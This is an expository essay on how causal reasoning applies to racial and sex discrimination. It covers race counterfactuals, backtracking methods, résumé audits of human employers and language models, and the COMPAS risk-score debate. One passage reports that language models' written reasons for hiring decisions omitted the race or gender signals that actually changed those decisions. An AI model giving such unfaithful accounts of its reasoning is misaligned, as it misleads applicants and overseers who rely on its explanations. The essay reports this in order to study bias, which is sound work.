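Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that it doesn't matter whether changing someone's race is feasible, and thinks it doesn't matter whether they would remain the same person. For Weinberger, the counterfactual requires that race can vary independently of a person's other properties. The change must also be relevant to the question being asked. In one thought experiment Weinberger discusses, scientists edit a fetus's genes to change the child's race, understood biologically. The child might then lead such a different life that they never apply for the job, so this is presumably not the change a rejected candidate has in mind when asking whether race affected the employer's decision.

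Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the *perception* of race. The treatment is then the decision-maker's belief that the applicant is black or white. The applicant's education and experience are settled before the decision-maker forms that belief, so they count as background and not as effects of the treatment.

This approach gives a clear experiment but leaves much out. Weinberger points out that an employer's perception cannot explain why an applicant lacks qualifications that earlier discrimination kept the applicant from getting. In the invented case, the approach leaves out the whole effect, because nothing in the tool corresponds to perceiving the applicant's group.

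Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, also doubt that a decision-maker perceives race separately from the rest of a file. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to bring charges. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)],

where Y is the charging decision, b and w stand for perceiving the arrested person as Black or white, and x stands for everything else in the file. Suppose x includes a record with no earlier arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is more surprising for the Black arrestee than for the white one. The two files are identical on paper but do not mean the same to the reader. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace x with bx in one term and wx in the other. They cite an experiment by Kunda and Thagard in which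 people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, a higher charging rate for white arrestees than for arrestees of another race with the same record would show discrimination against the white arrestees only if prosecutors should interpret both groups' records the same way. They still think experiments are possible, as long as researchers state what they think the perception of race includes and what treatment they consider fair.

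Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception for a different reason, which is that people disagree about what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a partial answer to this objection. An anthropologist who doesn't believe in witches can still study how villagers react to a woman in a pointed hat, as long as the anthropologist knows what the villagers believe. Similarly, a researcher can study what employers or prosecutors associate with race without settling what makes someone a member of a racial group. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree with Kasirzadeh and Smart that assumptions about these associations must rest on a theory of what race is.

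Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", such as names, neighbourhoods and skin colour, and that researchers can vary one at a time. Such a study measures the effect of that one component, so researchers still have to argue that the result applies to race. Kohler-Hausmann also worries that changing one component may change how it relates to the others. If researchers flooded a city's employers with applications from men called Jamal, recruiters might change their minds about who has that name. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that researchers can usually ignore this problem in small experiments, but not in a large change of policy.

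Weinberger proposes that experiments with names manipulate a *signal* of race. Researchers assign the names at random, so within the experiment a name carries no information about anyone's race, but it still affects employers because they treat it as if it did. This explains why the researchers are studying race discrimination and not a dislike of certain names. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociology and on moral views about discrimination.

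Mossé and colleagues object that the proposal works only if the name is not itself part of race. The same would have to be true of schools, neighbourhoods and social class whenever a researcher varied them. If all of these are only signals of race, little is left of race itself except appearance and ancestry, and constructivists think race is much more than that. Weinberger answers that a socially constructed category can be distinct from its outward signs. This seems right for a first name, but it is harder to accept for a person's standing in a social hierarchy.

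### Race as a coarser description

Mossé and colleagues accept that names and schools may be part of race, but deny that this is a problem. A bird that pecks at anything red would peck at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change the object's colour from red to blue without also changing its shade, but the experiment is still possible, because changing crimson to cyan is one way of changing red to blue.

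They therefore use two causal models, one with a person's detailed attributes and one with race. An *alignment* assigns each detailed profile to a race. It is *causally consistent* if changing the details and then translating into the coarser model gives the same result as translating first and then making the change there. In the bird example, every way of turning a red object blue must have the same effect on pecking. Modularity then has to hold within each model, but not between race and the attributes that make it up.

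Race may not pass this test. Mossé and colleagues concede that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Suppose, in the case of the invented tool, that a person's name and school are both part of belonging to group 1. Changing the name adds nothing to the score because the tool does not read names, but changing the school to a listed one adds 2 points. "The effect of group membership" then has no single value until someone decides how much each change should count. Mossé and colleagues say this decision is partly moral, and they leave open whether race is consistent enough, even approximately, to work as a cause across many settings.

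Researchers also have to choose whom to compare. Suppose a man and a woman attend job interviews with the same résumé and answers, and both wear skirts and make-up. The test holds clothing constant, but the woman meets expectations about dress and the man does not. It is a good test if employers ought to treat those two people alike, but it is a poor way to learn how employers treat ordinary male and female applicants.

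Some critics conclude that discrimination needs a constitutive explanation instead of a causal one. Mossé and colleagues respond with an example from these critics, in which Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". One can ask whether Oona would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or whether she would be if society had different norms for children. Both are causal questions, but only the first requires imagining Oona in a different category.

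The rejected applicant can ask the same two questions: whether the employer would have sent an invitation if the applicant had belonged to group 0, and whether it would have done so if members of group 1 had the same access to listed schools as everyone else. In both cases, the applicant would have attended a listed school, scored 5 and received an invitation, but only the first question requires imagining the applicant as a member of another group.

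### Which question the objection hits harder

The objection does not rule out flipping the attribute in the data, because the difference in the model's output, f(1, x) − f(0, x), has a definite value whatever race is. Modularity is not a problem either, because the auditor can fill in each entry separately. The value entered does not even have to be meaningful, since the neural network in the experiment by Wachter and colleagues produced predictions for students whose race was 0.9.

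But the earlobe example also applies to changing the entry in the data. If the column recorded earlobes instead of race or sex, changing the entry could give exactly the same numbers. The change shows that the tool uses the column, but understanding why that matters requires knowing what the column stands for in society.

A company that tells an applicant "If you had been white, you would have been invited" may mean only that the tool would have given a different output for the same form with "white" entered for race. The applicant will probably take it to mean that they would have been invited if they had lived as a white person. The group bonus case showed that the first statement can be true when the second is false. The company could avoid the stronger claim by describing only the change to the form, as in "With the entry for race changed to white and every other entry the same, the tool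 would have invited you." Explanations that mention only Python do not raise this difficulty.

The objection is more serious for the causal question, because a total effect includes everything that race influences. An analyst has to separate what race influences from what it consists of, and the division into direct and indirect effects depends on how this is done. In the invented case, the whole effect counts as indirect because group affects the decision only through the school. But if attending an unlisted school is part of what it is to belong to group 1, the school is not a separate step between group and decision, and a tool that scores schools is already scoring group membership.

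In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. In a 2022 talk of the same title, Hu argued that attempts to answer this by separating the causal effects of race fail because of their "metaphysical timidity", and that a constructivist theory of race does better. Under such a theory, using the school list could count as discrimination by group even if no causal path were measured. The theory would also need a way to tell which correlated facts are part of the category. In the invented case, half of group 1 attended a listed school, so attendance alone cannot determine who belongs to the group.

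Some causal questions about the employer don't depend on whether the idea of changing a person's race makes sense. For example, changing the tool to ignore schools and lowering its cutoff to 3 would close the gap between the groups.

### Keeping race fixed and changing the background

*Backtracking counterfactuals* offer another way to avoid changing a person's race. The analyst leaves every equation in the structural causal model as it is, supposes a different result, and works out which different background conditions would have led to it. In Pearl's procedure, by contrast, the analyst keeps the person's background factors and overrides one equation, such as the one that determines the person's group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formally defined backtracking counterfactuals in 2023.

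The analyst has to specify P(U* | U), which says how plausible each alternative set of background factors U* is for someone whose actual factors are U. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Update the joint distribution of U and U*, using the person's actual record and the result that the analyst is supposing.
2. Drop the actual factors U, which leaves a distribution over the alternatives.
3. Run the unchanged equations on these alternatives to see what else would have been different.

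In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) study discrimination by holding fixed the factors a person cannot change and letting the others vary with the frequencies found in the population. They then ask what would explain a different decision for this person "as they actually are or could be".

In their hiring example, an employer makes an offer to everyone who either has the required qualifications or belongs to the majority:

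Ŷ = Q ∨ A,

where Ŷ is the offer, Q means being qualified, A means belonging to the majority, and ∨ means "or". A member of the minority can get an offer in only one way, by being qualified. A member of the majority gets one with or without qualifications. This difference in *opportunity* exposes the discrimination, and nobody has to imagine a member of the minority as a member of the majority.

To measure opportunity, the analyst chooses an *opportunity set* S, the things that should count as a person's chances to get the job. A tool gives two groups g and g′ equal opportunity if, for every possible decision y*,

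P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g′).

The asterisks mark values in the alternative scenario. In words, the scenarios that lead to a given decision should involve the same mix of qualifications in both groups. An individual version compares one person's scenarios with those of the whole population.

In the invented case, S consists of Python and experience, and we hold each person's group and school fixed. The table shows which qualifications people have in the scenarios where the employer invites them.

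| Qualifications when invited | Group 0 | Group 1 | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and three years | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Python and one year | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| No Python and three years | 33% | 25% | 0% |

The tool does not give the groups equal opportunity. The rejected applicant needs both qualifications to get an invitation, while either one is enough for anybody in group 0. The figures for the two groups are proportions among the people the employer invites, so they need no counterfactual reasoning. The applicant's own column does need it, because the employer did not invite this person.

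Bynum and colleagues define *effort* as the difficulty of moving from a person's present qualifications to those in the alternative scenarios. The analyst chooses how to measure difficulty, and that choice can determine the result. If difficulty is the average number of changes across all successful scenarios, rejected applicants in both groups need 4/3 changes. If it is the smallest number of changes that would succeed, they need 1 in group 0 and 1.25 in group 1. The first measure hides this difference because, for people with a listed school, it includes scenarios in which they change more than they need to.

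Bynum and colleagues also ran simulations with age as the protected attribute. When two qualifications were equally common in both age groups, any model that used only things people could change gave individuals equal opportunity. But when one qualification depended partly on age-related circumstances, such as access to training, no model did. Even choosing people at random would fail, because it would still select unequally qualified people from unequally qualified groups. In the data on law students, every predictor failed once the opportunity set included the entrance test, even a random predictor and one that satisfied counterfactual fairness.

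These failures disappear if the analyst leaves the unequal qualification out of the opportunity set, so the analyst must make the same kind of moral judgment as when sorting causal paths into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The method also assumes that a qualification means the same thing in each group, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny for arrest records. And it does not tell an applicant whether a white person in their place would have been hired.

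### Choosing what may differ

If every background factor may vary, backtracking can bring back the supposition it was meant to avoid, because background conditions that put the applicant in group 0 could explain the invitation. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (October 2026), De Aguas and Jullum therefore ask the analyst to choose a *scope*, the set of background factors that may differ, while all others keep their actual values. Bynum and colleagues had already held some factors fixed in this way. De Aguas and Jullum develop a general method and separate the choice of scope from the choice of a *kernel*, which specifies how plausible each change within the scope is.

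If the scope covers only Python, the explanation for an invitation is that the rejected applicant knows Python. If it covers only the background factor for schooling, the explanation is a listed school. If it covers only experience, and experience can be only one year or three, there is no explanation, because the applicant already has three years and scores 3. De Aguas and Jullum would call an invitation *infeasible* within that scope. The same problem arises in Bynum and colleagues' hiring example. With group membership fixed, no change in qualifications could lead the employer to reject a member of the majority, so there is nothing to compare for rejections.

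A wider scope keeps every result feasible in a narrower one, provided its kernel still allows the same changes, but it may also add explanations the analyst did not want. The kernel is harder to justify than the scope, because data on actual people do not generally show which alternative background belongs with which person. Two analysts with the same data and scope could disagree about whether Python or a listed school is the more plausible explanation. De Aguas and Jullum suggest varying the kernel to see how much the answer depends on it, and try this on the Adult income data.

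To hold race fixed, the analyst may have to do more than leave race's own background factor out of the scope. If birthplace influences race, as in the graph Rho and colleagues drew for COMPAS, the analyst must also hold birthplace fixed.

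## Testing hiring tools for an effect of race or sex

Researchers can measure how employers respond to signs of race without first settling what race is. In a *correspondence study*, they randomly assign names associated with different races to made-up job applications, send the applications to employers, and count the replies. Social scientists have tested human employers this way since about 1970, and researchers now run the same experiment on language models that screen résumés.

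### Human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, office and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they chose two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly chose one résumé to receive a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh.

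The callback rate was 9.65% for the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% for the 2,435 with African-American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment that also let them compare individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from a starting rate of 25.1% according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials. Applicants with these names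 therefore received about 8% fewer replies, compared with a third fewer in the earlier study. The two experiments covered different employers and jobs, so this doesn't show that discrimination fell by that much.

The gap was concentrated in certain companies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants. Their method limits the expected share of wrongly identified companies to 5%. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others women.

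### What the random draw achieves

Data on real workers rarely settle whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that researchers don't. A random draw removes this problem. Let Z be 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the replies that one résumé would bring under each. Nothing about the résumé or the employer influences the draw, so Z is independent of both potential outcomes, and

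E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The left side is the observable gap in reply rates, and the right side is the average effect of the name. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, résumés with White names averaged 7.86 years of experience and those with African-American names averaged 7.83, and 72% in each group listed a college degree.

The draw does not prevent interference between applicants, since an employer may stop calling once a few interviews are arranged. The experiment also strictly measures the effect of a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but not to many of the people they asked. An employer who overlooks a name, or doesn't connect it with a race, can't respond to race, so in such cases the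 experiment understates how differently employers treat applicants whose race they know.

Names may also suggest social class, so the gap in callbacks could overstate the effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rate for each name with the education of mothers whose children had that name, and found little relation. They also found that an address in a better neighbourhood helped African-American applicants no more than White ones, which they think is hard to explain if employers were inferring class from the names.

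First names are also a clue to age, because they go in and out of fashion. An auditor who compares a name popular in the 1960s with one popular in the 1990s may be measuring an effect of age. For this reason, Yu and colleagues drew the first names for their artificial résumés according to both sex and age.

### Language models in place of recruiters

With software, an auditor can submit the same résumé for the same job under both names, which would make a human recruiter suspicious.

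Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and 6,006 real job postings. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no for 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave these answers:

| Answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to the White name only | 953 |
| Yes to the Black name only | 443 |
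| The same to both | 22,628 |

The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, about the same as the gap among the human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Changing the name changed the result in nearly 6% of pairs, and the Black name did better in almost a third of those.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, but ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

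A model can show this kind of preference without rating minorities more favourably on other traits. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, which judged people from a name and two bland sentences, such as "Routine suits me fine". All 19 rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names. All 19 also rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, but the difference was not significant for any single model. Hireability was the only trait on which the models consistently favoured minority names.

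Earlier audits had found different results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put names on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions. For each description, they kept the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether each group's names were equally common among them. White names were significantly more common in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. Male names were significantly more common in 52% and female names in 11%. These are percentages of tests, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

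Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found moderate race and gender disparities, which changed little when they varied the application materials or how they described the task to the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, list this study among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities.

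Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap between Black and White names in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and its confidence interval ruled out anything much above half a point. However, they used only 12 different applicant profiles for hiring.

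All these audits tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own instructions. Wilson and Caliskan note that most commercial screening tools are closed to outside review, and applicants who suspect that a tool discriminates may have to sue, as some have sued the software company Workday.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Studies that change one thing and keep the rest the same are more useful. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the *prompt*, the instructions that a model receives along with a résumé. They began with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, then added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture.

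| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names: White names more common in print than Black ones, then equally common (Wilson and Caliskan) | White names ahead in 85% of tests, Black names in 9% | White names ahead in 22%, Black names in 52% |
| Prompt: company details added, Mistral Small 24B (Karvonen and Marks) | Black candidates ahead by 2 points | Black candidates ahead by 11 points |
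| Model: GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4o-mini (Gao and colleagues) | White names ahead by 2.1 points | Black names ahead by 0.6 points |
| Task: rating applicants singly, then ranking four together (Vohra and Ravikiran) | Black names ahead by 0.05 on a five-point scale, not significant after correction | No clear difference |

In their main test, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appear in print about five and a half times as often as the Black names, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. Using equally common names would separate the effect of race from the effect of a name's rarity. But many real applicants with distinctively Black names have rare names, and a screener that marks down rare names will mark these applicants down. Tests with the two sets of names therefore measure slightly different causal effects.

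Changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks added company details, they found gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. They suspected that the company's praise of diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large after they deleted it. In commercial models, the racial gap disappeared when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and mostly switched reasoning off, so their finding of no clear gap may not hold for an employer who writes longer instructions.

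Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction changed because developers now train models differently after the models have learned from text. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. Model age also can't explain all the differences between audits. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.0 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, but Vohra and Ravikiran, who also tested it, found no clear gap in the combined results of their five models.

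The last row of the table shows whether a reversal found in charitable aid also occurs in hiring. In a study by Lukk, models favoured minority applicants for aid when rating them one at a time, but put some of them lower when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, but they allowed the models to rank applicants equally, which Lukk did not.

They also gave models four copies of one application that differed only in the applicant's name. The models always ranked the copies equally and, when asked afterwards what such requests were for, usually described a test of bias. But the models also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings are not evidence of a hidden racial preference.

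Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test. In these rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of any group's names, but the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

One of their own checks shows how easily confounding can return. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, a Black name seemed to lower an application's score by 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But the Black and White names in that subset were on different applications. When the names were compared on the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

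### What changing the name leaves out

A name audit estimates

E[Y(n₁, x) − Y(n₀, x)],

where n₁ and n₀ are names that signal different groups and x is the rest of the application. The average is over the applications that the researchers wrote. Like a direct effect, this quantity holds the rest of the résumé fixed, but it is the effect of a signal of race, and critics dispute how much of race a signal can stand for. It also depends on x. In Boston and Chicago, the gap was 2.3 points for the weaker résumés and 4.1 for the stronger ones, so a different mix of résumés would have given a different average.

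When a résumé scores differently under two names, the difference doesn't show whether one name raised the score or the other lowered it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names to the same résumés without them. Some models scored the named versions lower, and others scored them higher. A Gemini model gave one weak résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name.

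The invented employer's tool doesn't read names, so it would pass a name audit despite the 25-point effect of its school list. Employment gaps raise the same problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave such gaps to 45% of their résumés, under White and African-American names alike. Among real applicants, one group may have more gaps, for example because its members more often stop work to look after children. A screener that penalises gaps would then put that group at a disadvantage, which an experiment with matched résumés would not measure.

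Amazon's experimental recruiting tool discriminated through wording. The company had trained it on résumés from past applicants, most of whom were men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon discovered the problem in 2015 and later abandoned the project. An audit that changed only the names on résumés would have found nothing wrong unless the tool also responded to names. Changing Emily to Greg on a résumé that mentioned a women's chess club would have left the club, and therefore the penalty, in place. A résumé without such a phrase would not have received this penalty under either name.

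An experimenter can also vary the wording to detect such a penalty. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary, each acting as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions had a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

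Keita and colleagues then varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 of the résumés and four models. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, and where they had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that changed only the name, title and pronouns would have missed much of the difference. The share depends on how strongly the descriptions were worded, and the researchers took them from lists that a language model had written. Real résumés differ in this way to some extent. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often wrote words like "cared" and "volunteered", men more often wrote "repaired" and "competed", and these differences were related to who got hired.

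The advantage for men also shows that an audit's result depends on which decision it tests. Most newer models in the test by Gao and colleagues favoured women when deciding whom to call. A model could be more likely to call a woman and still suggest a lower salary for her, though the two audits used different prompts and mostly different models.

Colleges can also signal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. This alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach.

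To test this, they changed how the models represent race internally. As a language model reads, it turns the text into lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of texts that signalled race through names or stated it outright, and averaged the activations for the Black and the White versions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u along which the model represents race. They then replaced each activation v with

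v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This removes most of the information about race along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for gender. The gap between the colleges shrank sharply, which suggests that the models had indeed been treating the college as a sign of race. No experimenter can do this to a human recruiter, and it requires access to the inside of the model, which the makers of commercial tools rarely give.

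### Asking the screener for an explanation

Counterfactual explanations of a résumé screener's rejections usually involve skills, such as Python and cloud computing in an example from *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023). But in the 953 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White name, it would also have been true to tell the rejected applicant that a different name would have brought a call. This would have been false for most rejected applicants with Black names, because the model would have rejected them under the White name too. Applicants can't tell from the audit's average of 2.1 points which of these groups they are in.

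Explanations might have exposed the bias in Amazon's tool sooner than a name audit. Greene and colleagues argue that the bias could have come to light if explanations had often mentioned gender or words related to women. A woman whose résumé mentioned a women's chess club, for example, might have learned that the tool would have rated her higher without that word. Women without such a word on their résumés would have learned nothing about the penalty, so someone would have had to collect explanations from many applicants to see the pattern.

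The explanation would also have been easy to act on, since anyone can delete a line from a résumé. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that some minority applicants already remove or reword memberships that reveal their background. A rule allowing only actionable explanations would therefore not have hidden this proxy, but applicants who followed the explanation would have had to conceal a fact about themselves that should not have counted.

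Language models can also generate written reasons for their decisions, which an employer might pass on as explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined such reasons in tests where race or gender had clearly affected the results. They checked the reasons with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before it answers, and it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the signal of race or gender, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

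For each of those 63 résumés, an attribute flip gives a counterfactual explanation that identifies the signal, which is missing from the model's stated reasons. Those reasons may still be true. A rejected candidate may have lacked experience, and more experience might also have changed the decision, but nobody had tested that. A counterfactual explanation comes from running the model again with an altered résumé, whereas a stated reason is more text from the same model and may sound convincing even if the factor it mentions made no difference.

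A name can affect how a model describes an applicant even when it doesn't change the decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million summaries that four models had written of résumés with different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the words of praise or criticism varied slightly with the name, mostly in the summaries with the most extreme wording. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions became less stable in both directions, but no group consistently lost out. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this instability.

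## Criminal-justice risk scores

An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under two names, but only the company behind COMPAS can rerun its tool on an altered record. Outside researchers have worked mostly from the scores that COMPAS gave to defendants in one Florida county, and they disagree about what those scores show. Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself. "Is the algorithm biased against African-Americans?", the causal question in the criminal-justice example of Shmueli and colleagues, could mean any of these:

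- Does the tool make more mistakes about black defendants, or more harmful ones?
- Does the same score go with the same rate of rearrest in each group?
- Would a defendant's score have been different if the defendant had belonged to another race?
- Does race affect the arrest records that feed the tool, and that researchers later use to check it?

Only the last two are causal.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It turns questionnaire answers and criminal records into several scores, including one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a violent offence. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

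### Two measures of error

ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and searched public records for later arrests. They had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 people. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below come from their counts.

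| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: higher-risk rating among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate: low-risk rating among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: new arrest among people with a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures but used different measures. ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Northpointe replied that the relevant measure was predictive value, because a judge should be able to read a higher-risk rating the same way for every defendant. By that measure, COMPAS does about equally well for both groups, and slightly better for black defendants.

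In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups have different *base rates*, here the share of each group that is arrested again. A hypothetical tool that rates 100 people in each of two groups shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 50 | 20 |
| No new arrest | 50 | 80 |
| High-risk rating, new arrest | 30 | 12 |
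| High-risk rating, no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False-negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

A high-risk rating has the same predictive value in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each. But among people who are not arrested again, members of group A are four times as likely as members of the other group to be rated high-risk. The developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 10% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, but the tool would then miss 85% of the people in group A who are arrested again.

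Chouldechova's formula covers the general case. If p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Two groups with different base rates (p) can't have the same predictive value, false-positive rate and false-negative rate unless the tool makes no mistakes. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap comes from base rates. If white defendants had had the same predictive value and false-negative rate as black defendants, their lower rate of new arrests would still have given them a false-positive rate of 27%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants.

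These numbers compare different people, not the same people with their race changed, so none of them is a causal effect. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Changing a defendant's race would not change that model's score. Equal error rates would be just as inconclusive, because a tool could add points for race and still have the same error rates in each group.

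ProPublica also ran a regression, which estimates how a result varies with one factor while others stay the same. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and any new arrest in the next two years, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. This is closer to a causal estimate, but a later arrest can't have influenced a score that already existed. Adjusting for later arrests makes sense only if the question is whether defendants with the same later arrest outcome got the same score, which is again a question about errors.

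### What goes into the score

Northpointe (2011) published the form of the violence score in a guide for practitioners:

Violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

Noncompliance includes breaking the terms of probation. The company keeps the weights w secret. According to the guide, the main factors in the general score are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Race appears in neither description. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the sheriff's records.

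Accounts of the number of inputs differ. ProPublica wrote of 137 questions, and many researchers repeated the figure. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls the figure highly misleading, because most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". But one input can combine several answers. Rudin and colleagues count about 40 items behind the two recidivism scores, in addition to the two ages. One question on the form asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage compared with other people, so the answers can easily reflect race.

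If the company's description is right, COMPAS has no race entry, so nobody can perform an attribute flip on it and the score cannot depend directly on such an entry. Race can still affect the score through arrests, work, schooling or drug use. For example, heavier policing in a neighbourhood leads to more arrests, and earlier first arrests, for the same conduct. Age is different because race doesn't affect when someone was born. If black defendants are younger on average, and so score higher, that part of the racial gap in scores is spurious in the causal sense, although a defendant may find it just as objectionable.

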